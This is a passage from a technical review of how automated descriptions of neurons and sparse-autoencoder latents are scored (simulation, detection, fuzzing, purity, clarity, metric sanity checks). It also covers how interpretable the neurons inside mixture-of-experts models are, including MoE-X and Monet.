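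Choi and colleagues suggest collecting people's predictions of activations from a description and fine-tuning the simulator on them, so that it doesn't learn to reward wording that people find hard to interpret.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used simulation to judge explainers that describe a model's internal vectors directly. It trained the explainers on SAE latents from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 1,550 others, using existing descriptions as the reference answers. Those descriptions had an average simulation score of only 0.433, so an explainer that reproduced them perfectly would still leave most of the variation in the activations unexplained. The trained explainers could beat that score.

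In 2026, Chen tested Jev, a simulator that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each instead of generating text. Chen asked one question per token, with ten ordered activation levels as the answers, and took the expected level, much as Bills and colleagues did with the probabilities of the numbers. On 49 SAE latents from GPT-2 small, Jev's average score was 0.331. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.194 with the same descriptions and passages and the original all-at-once prompt.

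The improvement on OpenAI's original data is smaller. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's descriptions unchanged, Jev's simulations averaged 0.197 and GPT-4's averaged 0.160. If poor simulation had been the main reason for the low scores in 2023, one would expect a larger gain. But this result comes from a single newer simulator, and Chen did not test any current commercial language model as a simulator.

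For image models, the simulator can be a model that compares images with text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, which rates how well a text fits an image. The paper treats that rating as the simulated activation and correlates it with the real activation over a set of images. *LINE* (2026) uses the same procedure to compare methods of describing neurons.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* applied simulation to the latents of SAEs for image models. With standard SAEs on the image model DINO, the average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the dataset. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of latents active scored substantially lower. The study computed each latent's correlation from only ten held-out images, so individual scores are imprecise, but between 66% and 80.5% of the latents in the standard SAEs showed a statistically significant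 correlation.

### How to read a score

A low score doesn't by itself show that a unit is polysemantic. OpenAI says a neuron might have no good short description because it represents many distinct concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The score can't distinguish these cases, because in both every available description predicts the neuron's activations badly.

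A latent can also score low because the explainer missed a good description. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, one latent activated at 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$" in the same passage. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign in financial data, and the description scored 0.38. "Currency symbols" would probably have scored much better, and the latent looks like a good candidate for monosemanticity. Best-of-k selection reduces this problem.

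A reasonable description can also score poorly when several units share a concept, because the concept's everyday name is then too broad for any one of them. Bricken and colleagues studied an SAE latent that is highly specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Its activations had a correlation of only 0.38 with a formula that measures how much more likely a string is as base64 than as ordinary text. They think this is mostly because the formula also picks out hexadecimal strings, which use a smaller set of characters and have a latent of their own. A latent for Hebrew had a correlation of 0.55 with a formula for Hebrew script, partly because another latent responds to the first part of many Hebrew characters.

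A weak simulator lowers scores too. This affects comparisons between units less, provided that the same simulator scores all of them and simulates both groups' concepts about equally well. To diagnose a low score, researchers can try other descriptions and a better simulator. If the score stays low, the unit may have several meanings or one that nobody can name.

High scores can mislead as well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited descriptions of the top-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's neurons by checking whether the strings that activate a neuron are the ones its description covers. Precision was only 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fit a description did not activate its neuron. This is partly because the simulation score, in EleutherAI's view, is biased towards recall. It favours descriptions that cover most of the activating text, even if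 they also cover much that doesn't activate the unit.

A description can also omit one of a unit's meanings with little effect on its score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens overall. If the strongest activations all come from mentions of Socrates, both the description and the top test passages will be about Socrates. Assuming mentions are spread evenly through the text, ten random 64-token passages would together contain no activity about 94% of the time. The description "Socrates" could then score close to 1.

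A polysemantic unit can score as well as a monosemantic one if its description lists every meaning. In the worked example, if the description is "chess moves or legal citations" and the simulator predicts 7 on the citation, the score rises from 0.76 to 0.999, the same as for the neuron that responds only to chess. The new description is accurate, but the neuron still has two unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* uses this effect to improve the correlation with the real activations by describing each meaning of a neuron separately. That is sensible for predicting what the neuron does, but the score then provides little evidence about whether the neuron is monosemantic.

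*DUNE* (2026), which deals with image models, avoids the problem with a score called SIM@1. This score uses only one concept per unit and predicts the unit's activation on held-out images from the estimated presence of that concept. A unit that responds to two unrelated things therefore scores lower, even when a person could describe both perfectly.

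## Scoring by classification: detection, fuzzing and purity

A simulator estimates a number for every token, which is slow and expensive. Classification scoring requires much less output from a language model, which reads a description and answers yes or no about a whole text or about the tokens marked in it. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for SAE latents, using 100 texts per latent.

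| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing, and token-by-token simulation about 30 times as much. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 with the new pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

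Paulo and colleagues also had a principled reason for the change. An SAE latent is inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly. A rule that predicted the latent's average non-zero activation whenever it should fire, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating texts. This suits sparse latents better than neurons, which may be slightly active on nearly every token. To score a neuron this way, researchers first have to choose a threshold for "active", and the score can change with it.

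### What the scorer sees

In detection, the scorer receives the description and five texts in random order, without activations. It returns a list such as [1,0,0,0,1], where 1 means the text fits the description. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the description is of words for American football positions, specifically the tight end. The scorer should accept a text about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

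Fuzzing uses the same format but marks some tokens in each text. In some texts the latent fired on the marked tokens, and in others it didn't. The scorer accepts a text only if every marked token fits the description. With the football description, it should accept a text in which "tight end" is marked. It should reject a text about offensive line coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked, even though that text is also about football.

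A description can score high on fuzzing but low on detection. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento...". Its description began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The fuzzing score was 0.90, because a scorer that sees "is" marked can easily tell it is a linking verb. The detection score was 0.43, below chance. Nearly every English text contains a linking verb, and the description didn't identify the kind of sentence in which the latent fires.

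Fuzzing is also easier than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the active tokens. A latent with the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" had a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of 0.19. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognise a marked link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the link would activate the latent.

Using these scores, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents were significantly easier to describe than neurons. Neurons scored higher when only the most active ones on each token counted as active, but still well below the latents. Sparsity therefore explains part of the difference, but apparently not all of it.

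### From answers to a score

Suppose the test contains 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, and the scorer accepts 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Recall, the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, is 80/100 = 0.80. The scorer also correctly rejects 90 of the 100 non-activating texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates:

(0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is also 0.85 because the two groups are the same size. Precision is the share of accepted texts that activate the unit, here 80/90, or 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall:

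F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20) = 0.84

The 10 in the denominator counts the wrongly accepted texts and the 20 counts the activating texts that the scorer missed.

Some researchers report AUC instead, as van der Ben and colleagues do for both detection and fuzzing. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. It is most useful when the scorer gives graded answers, such as its probability of saying yes. If the answers are only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

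These scores come from a test set in which half of the texts activate the unit, far more than in ordinary data. Suppose the unit fires on one ordinary text in 1,000. Among 100,000 such texts, 100 would activate it, and the scorer would accept 80 of them. It would also accept 10% of the other 99,900, or 9,990 texts. Only 80 of the 10,070 accepted texts, about 0.8%, would activate the unit. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.85, because it doesn't depend on how common activating texts are, but F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.016.

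The general formula for precision is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of texts that activate the unit, R is recall, and F is the share of non-activating texts that the scorer accepts. When π is small, precision depends heavily on F, and 100 non-activating texts can't measure F accurately enough. Even if the scorer rejected all 100, an F of nearly 3% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% level. With recall at 0.80, that would mean a precision of just 2.6%.

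The wrongly accepted texts may result from the scorer's careless judgements as well as from a loose description. But a balanced test can also give an excellent score to a description that is too broad. Suppose the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" is active in one text in 1,000, while the word "stop" appears in five in 1,000. A perfect scorer given the description "the word *stop*" would accept every activating text and only about 0.4% of the rest. Its expected balanced accuracy would be 0.998, although four out of five texts that fit the description don't activate the latent. Including non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones would help expose the error, but the score still wouldn't measure precision on ordinary text.

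### Surprisal, embedding and agreement between scores

Paulo and colleagues introduced two further classification scores that don't require the scorer to answer a question. Surprisal scoring measures how much a description z helps a language model predict a text x:

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

Here z̃ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". If z is good, the difference should be larger for activating texts than for non-activating ones. The score is the AUC for separating the two groups by this difference.

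Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each text into vectors. The score is the AUC from ranking the texts by their similarity to the description. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents. An embedding model with 7 billion parameters did not score significantly better.

To compare the scores, Paulo and colleagues computed each one for 800 descriptions. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 texts on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations.

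| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on identifying the right tokens. It also agrees best with human judgments, though with only 81 descriptions, its lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing scores unreliable under every pipeline change they tested. Surprisal and embedding scores agree much more with each other (0.79) than with simulation or human judgments. They are useful for discarding bad descriptions with little compute, but are weak evidence about an individual latent.

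Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score because the scores fail in different ways. One latent scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Its description covered words that connect clauses or indicate movement and progression. The embedding model correctly matched this description to texts that mention motion, but the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words in those texts. Paulo and colleagues also proposed intervention scoring, which tests a latent's effect on the model's output.

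### Purity

In detection, a language model tries to predict the correct answers, which come from the unit's recorded activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) reverses these roles. A language model first labels texts by whether they contain the described concept, and the unit's activations then serve as predictions of those labels. Purity measures whether the unit activates strongly only on texts that contain the concept.

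Puri and colleagues defined a text's activation as the largest absolute value on any of its tokens. For each unit, they drew 500 texts, 50 from among the strongest activations and 450 in equal numbers from four bands covering the whole range. A language model rated each text 0 if the concept was absent, 1 if it was partly expressed and 2 if it was clearly present. They discarded the texts rated 1, on which language models also agreed least. GPT-4o mini matched the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, 79% of those it rated 2 and only 45% of those it rated 1.

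They then sorted the remaining texts from highest to lowest activation and computed the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

At each point in the list, the precision pⱼ is the share of texts so far that contain the concept, and the recall rⱼ is the share of all texts containing the concept that have appeared so far. Recall increases only when the next text contains the concept, so with no ties the formula averages the precision at those points.

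If a neuron described as "chess moves" also responds to legal citations, its four strongest texts might be about chess, law, chess and law, in that order. If no other text mentions chess, precision is 1 at the first chess text and 2/3 at the second, so purity is their average, 0.83. Purity would be 1 for a neuron that responded only to chess.

However, if both chess texts ranked above both legal ones, the neuron with two meanings would also have a purity of 1. Average precision penalises an unrelated text only if it ranks above a text that contains the concept. Purity can therefore miss a second meaning that always activates the unit less strongly than the first.

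As with simulation, naming both meanings in the description raises the score. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a unit to encode unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them. Low purity can indicate polysemanticity, but high purity doesn't establish that a unit is monosemantic.

Later papers describe purity inconsistently. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) presents it as a measure of how well a description separates activating from non-activating examples, which is closer to detection. Van der Ben and colleagues first define it in terms of exclusivity, but later call it the semantic coherence of the activating examples. Under Puri and colleagues' definition, a unit's activating examples could be incoherent and still give a purity of 1 if the description listed every topic they covered.

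Purity catches problems that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues tested Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the whole sample. Choi and colleagues had selected descriptions and fine-tuned their explainer for high simulation scores, and Puri and colleagues think this raised those scores but lowered purity.

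Puri and colleagues also compared neurons and SAE latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same method to describe both. Average purity was 0.61 for the neurons and 0.69 for the latents, which fits the view that SAE latents are more monosemantic.

### Writing new text from the description

Researchers can also test a description on text written for the purpose. They give a language model only the description, have it write texts that should activate the unit, and then run those texts through the model under study.

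Puri and colleagues call their version clarity. They compare the written texts with texts drawn from ordinary data and compute |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a written text activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary one. Clarity is 1 if the two groups separate perfectly and 0 if A is one half, as it would be for an irrelevant description. Their responsiveness score applies the same formula to the rated texts they use for purity.

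One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts written about belts didn't activate it. Purity and responsiveness were high because the description was close enough to the concept to work on natural texts. This kind of error helps explain why the SAE latents had lower clarity than the neurons (0.57 against 0.67) despite their higher purity. A narrow latent needs an exact description, so low clarity doesn't mean that the latent has several meanings.

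Other versions define success differently. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early method, SASC, which measures how many standard deviations higher the average activation is on the written texts than on unrelated text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write ten sentences and counts how many activate the latent at more than half of its recorded maximum. This threshold is strict, so even a sentence that reaches 40% of the maximum counts as a failure.

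*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) scores latents without using descriptions. It gives GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 passages that activate a latent, asks for ten similar ones, and reports the share that also activate it. In preliminary experiments, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The paper also found latents that looked interpretable but had low sensitivity, so a clear pattern in the activating passages doesn't guarantee that the latent will activate on new examples of that pattern.

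Tests on generated text are good at exposing descriptions that are too broad, provided the generated texts cover the description's full range, but poor at exposing ones that are too narrow. If the chess-and-law neuron is described as "chess moves", every generated text will be about chess and should activate it, so the legal meaning will never come up.

These scores also tend to reach their ceiling. *LINE*, which generates images to test descriptions of vision neurons, doesn't use AUC to guide its search because AUC often saturates. For one image classifier, its final descriptions had an average AUC of 0.97 on generated images. On natural images, the neurons' activations had an average correlation of only about 0.06 with an automatic rating of how well each image fitted the same descriptions. The automatic rating may account for some of this gap, but success on generated examples doesn't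 imply that a description predicts activations in general.

### One framework for all the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all of these evaluations have the same form. A vector a lists the unit's activation on each input, a vector c records how far the described concept is present in each input, and a function s(a, c) compares the two to give a score. The methods differ in their inputs, in whether they label tokens or whole texts, in the choice of s, and in the source of c, which can be human raters, an existing dataset, a simulator, or the prompts used to generate new inputs.

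Suppose a neuron fires on pets, and the data consist of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" is perfect on both. If people see only the most activating inputs and judge whether the description fits, their judgments measure recall, so they can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

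Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for scores. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the correct concept labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They applied the tests to real units in vision and language models and to idealised neurons whose activations match a concept exactly. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every version. The table gives results for real units.

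| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC with the concept labels as the correct answers | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
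| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Cosine similarity and intersection over union, a close relative of F1, also pass. The measures that fail include the usual ones for detection and fuzzing, the top-and-random correlation from OpenAI's original work, and the Spearman correlation that Bricken and colleagues used. Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of the reversed AUC, which is biased towards narrow descriptions. Purity corresponds to the reversed precision–recall measure, which Oikarinen and colleagues call borderline because it passed on real units but failed for idealised neurons that fire on half of all inputs.

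Most of the failures come from rarity. Take an idealised neuron that fires on a share π of inputs, with a perfect description. Doubling the positive labels leaves recall at 1 and adds false positives on a share π/(1 − π) of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

1 − π / (2(1 − π))

For π = 0.1 this is 0.944, a clear drop. For π = 0.001 it is 0.9995, a drop of only 0.0005, which is less than the 0.001 that the test requires. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases, because precision is now one half no matter how rarely the neuron is active.

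F1 passes only if the inputs occur at their natural frequencies. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, doubling the labels of the rarer neuron would barely change F1 either, so replacing balanced accuracy with F1 doesn't fix a balanced detection test. Pearson correlation also depends on sampling. It passes on all inputs but fails when half of the sample comes from the top activations. Researchers can still oversample active inputs if they weight the results to correct for it.

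Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked which measures give correct descriptions higher scores than incorrect ones, using units whose function is known. Pearson correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. AUC scored 0.77, top-and-random correlation 0.66 and Spearman correlation 0.09. Many of these units were in a network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, so the ranking might differ for hidden neurons.

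### Asking people about more than the top activations

Human studies have mostly measured recall because it requires people to label only the few inputs that activate a neuron most. Calculating a correlation over all inputs requires labels for the whole dataset, but *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates this correlation from 90 images per neuron, with two raters for each image.

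They chose mostly images that activated the neuron strongly and that SigLIP rated as likely to contain the concept. They then weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

Rater error was the other obstacle, because the crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a single rater who sees 1,000 images would wrongly report it about 130 times and correctly report it about once. Combining the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present reduces this problem. With a prior of 1%, one positive rating raises the probability to only about 6%, and two raise it to 31%. Using SigLIP's rating of each image as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods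 reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

The study compared five methods of describing neurons, using 200 neurons from two vision models. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, even though it was limited to a fixed list of concepts. The two methods based on large language models averaged about 0.12. Both base their descriptions on the highest activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this makes the descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations. Linear Explanations is optimised for the whole range.

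## Scoring the neurons inside the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

An expert's neurons work like those of an ordinary feed-forward layer, except that the router selects the tokens they run on and scales their output. Before scoring such a neuron, researchers must therefore choose which value to treat as its activation and which tokens to measure it on.

### Which activation to score

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, treat all the experts in a layer as parts of one large network. Let hᵢ be the list of neuron activations in expert i, and Vᵢ the matrix that turns them into the expert's output, so that Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢhᵢ. The layer's output is then

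y = Σ gᵢVᵢhᵢ = Σ Vᵢ(gᵢhᵢ) = Vz

where V places the matrices V₁, V₂ and so on side by side, and z joins the lists g₁h₁, g₂h₂ and so on end to end. The rewriting works because the routing weight gᵢ is a single number, which can multiply the activations instead of the output. An MoE layer is therefore equivalent to one wide feed-forward layer whose activations are each expert's neurons multiplied by the routing weight. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the wide layer has 16,384 neurons. If the router selects two experts per token, at least 12,288 of those neurons are exactly zero on any given token.

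Yang and colleagues score these scaled activations. Other researchers use the raw activation hᵢ, without the routing weight. The choice can change what a neuron appears to respond to, as in this invented example of a neuron in an expert that receives Python code.

| Token | Raw activation | Routing weight | Scaled activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "class" in Python code | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| "def" in Python code | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
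| "class" in a text about schools | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" in a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scaled activations suggest that the neuron responds to Python keywords that begin a definition, most strongly to "def". The raw activations are highest on "class" and also include the text about schools. The model never computes the activation on that text, because the router doesn't select the expert there. Researchers can compute it anyway, but it would make the neuron look polysemantic because of a value that never affects the model's output.

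Counting only the tokens the router sends to the expert avoids this problem but makes the test easier. In the example, only the first two rows would remain, and the description "the words *class* and *def*" would predict them as well as one that mentions Python. The score then measures whether the neuron can be described once the router has chosen its expert.

Scaled activations have their own drawback, because they combine the neuron's behaviour with the router's. If a neuron had the same raw activation on every token, its scaled activation would still vary with the routing weight. That neuron, and every other like it in the expert, could get a good description and a high score, even though the description would be of the router's behaviour.

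### Why routing might produce cleaner neurons

The theoretical case rests on interference. Two features interfere only if the same neurons have to represent both, so a router that sends them to different experts keeps them apart. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this idea in toy models that compress a list of n features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each expert has a matrix W with one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. They measured how much of a dimension the expert devotes to each feature with a formula from Elhage and colleagues:

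Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the expert represents the feature. The denominator sums the squared overlaps of all features, including this one, with the feature's direction. If no other feature overlaps with it, the numerator and denominator are equal, so Dᵢ is 1. If one other feature of the same strength points in the opposite direction, Dᵢ is ½. In the pentagon that stores five features in two dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so each feature has 0.4 of a dimension.

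The five values of 0.4 add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. Chaudhari and colleagues found that dense and MoE models both use their full capacity in this way, so the difference between them lies in how many features share it. For a dense model, the number of features per dimension is ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns and m is the number of dimensions. Each fully represented feature contributes about 1 to the sum, so the pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension. For an MoE model, the measure is

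(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where k is the number of experts active at once and pₑ measures how much the router uses expert e. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared models with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model had the most features per dimension. The number fell with four experts of five dimensions each, fell further with ten experts of two dimensions, and was lowest with 20 experts of one dimension. The share of active experts stayed between 20% and 25%, so this comparison varies the number of experts more than routing sparsity. In separate experiments with two or three features, they made routing sparser by keeping one expert active while increasing the total number of experts. Most experts again showed less superposition than the dense model.

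Part of the trend with the number of experts may come from the formula. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to k, the number of active experts, so dividing by k gives a proper average. But the routing weights add up to 1, so dividing them by k lowers the result even if superposition stays the same. The three MoE models had one, two and five active experts, so this could produce a downward trend by itself. The comparison between the dense model and the model with four experts doesn't have this problem, because k is 1.

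The MoE models had less superposition, but the dense model reconstructed its input better than all of them at every level of feature sparsity, with a difference in loss of about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In a smaller comparison with 20 features and six dimensions in total, the dense model represented ten features and the MoE model eight, so some of the reduction in interference comes from representing fewer features.

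If no more than ten of 100 features are ever present together, an MoE model could in principle avoid both interference and loss by having a separate ten-dimensional expert for every possible set of ten features. But that would require about 17 trillion experts, so each expert in a real model has to handle many combinations of features.

The features in the toy models are also independent, whereas in real text some features occur together far more often than others. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that this favours routing unrelated subjects to the same expert. Two features in the same expert cause little trouble if they rarely occur together, so an expert can handle, say, chess and tax law with less interference than two branches of tax law. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the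 router to spread each subject over many experts.

For every expert in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted whether the router would select it. They then grouped the latents' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 latents fell into 10.8 clusters on average. If the expert had a single subject, they would fall into one cluster, and random latents would fall into about 16.6. The average for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was 11.3. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) also describes individual experts as polysemantic, but finds coherent groups of tokens by following the sequence of experts across several layers. Each neuron in a polysemantic expert could still respond to one thing, but the router only partly separates concepts.

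### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, an MoE model, to have more interpretable neurons. In preliminary tests on dense models, neurons were easier to interpret when the hidden layers were wider, and usually when fewer neurons were active at once. A standard MoE layer is wide, but almost all the neurons in the selected experts are active. With GELU, a common smooth activation function, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were non-zero on average.

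MoE-X makes two changes. The first is to use ReLU inside the experts, so that many neurons are exactly zero. The second is a router that favours the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. Computing every expert's activations to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from summary statistics of each expert's weights. It treats the weights that multiply each input coordinate as draws from a normal distribution. A neuron's value before the ReLU is then also normally distributed, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that depend on the input, and the expected number of active neurons is

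D · Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive. The estimates closely tracked the real numbers, with a correlation stronger than 0.95 in size. With ReLU experts and an ordinary router, about 313 neurons were active per token, and the new router reduced this to about 166.

The main test used small models trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess is useful because the position on the board is known at every move. Yang and colleagues defined 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3". They scored the neurons in the sixth of eight layers in two ways, neither of which uses a written description.

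Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property. For each property, it takes the highest F1 achieved by any neuron at any activation threshold, then averages these scores over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the whole board. It uses training games to find neurons with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On new positions, it predicts that a property is present if any of the neurons found for it is active, then scores the predicted board against the real one using F1.

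All the models in the table have the same number of active parameters. Switch is a standard MoE design, and Monet and PEER use very large numbers of small experts.

| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 (dense) | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Monet, horizontal version | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
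| Monet, vertical version | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |

Switch scores well above the dense model, and MoE-X improves on Switch mainly in reconstruction. Most of that improvement comes from ReLU, which raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 with the ordinary router, while the new router alone raised it only to 0.740. But ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so it doesn't make neurons more interpretable in every architecture.

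The comparison favours Switch and MoE-X because coverage takes the best neuron for each property, and their layers have 16,384 neurons to choose from, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In their preliminary study, Yang and colleagues reached a coverage of 0.53 with a dense model that had 8,192 neurons per layer, which is higher than any score in the table. The training runs may not be comparable, but the result suggests that width can raise coverage without routing.

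Yang and colleagues also started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, a technique known as upcycling, because each expert processes only a quarter of the tokens and would otherwise be undertrained. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, lower than the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer, though its coverage was slightly higher, at 0.398 against 0.377. The large advantage in reconstruction therefore depends on upcycling as well as on the architecture.

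Yang and colleagues also trained models on web text and scored 1,000 random units per model by detection, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Like Paulo and colleagues, they drew the activating passages equally from each tenth of the activation range. The neurons of the small MoE-X model scored about as well as the latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and those of the medium MoE-X model scored higher. The second result is weaker evidence about the architecture because the medium model is larger than GPT-2 Small.

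MoE-X has an advantage over an SAE because its neurons are part of the model and account for the layer's output exactly. Replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.8 to 31.6 on web text. The small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4.

Detection requires a clear distinction between active and inactive neurons, which ReLU provides. With GELU, nearly every neuron is non-zero whenever the router selects its expert. If any non-zero value counted as active, the correct answers would depend almost entirely on the router and be nearly the same for every neuron in an expert. The result of comparing ReLU and GELU experts therefore depends heavily on the activation threshold.

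### Why Monet's own results look so different

Monet scored below the dense model in the chess test, although its name stands for "mixture of monosemantic experts". Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) report considerable evidence for that description in *Monet*, but they examined a different unit and used different tests.

A Monet layer has 262,144 experts, which the model assembles from parts. In the horizontal version, there are 512 possible first halves and 512 possible second halves, and each pair forms an expert:

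Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where U and V are learned matrices and b and c are learned constants. All 512 experts that share a first half also share the same hidden neurons. Park and colleagues treat the whole expert as the unit, and its routing score as the activation. Yang and colleagues scored hidden neurons multiplied by routing weights. In PEER, the two kinds of unit coincide, since each expert has a single hidden neuron.

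Park and colleagues show tokens with high routing scores for selected experts. One expert responds to the names of US states. Two others respond to "Bay", one in geographical names such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". Some of the labels don't fit all of their examples. The expert labelled "Bay Areas" responds more often to "Water" in the names of water authorities, including one in Portland, and the one labelled "Chemical Compounds" also responds to "Formula F1" and to thyroid hormones. Like any list of top activations, these examples don't show what the experts do at lower scores.

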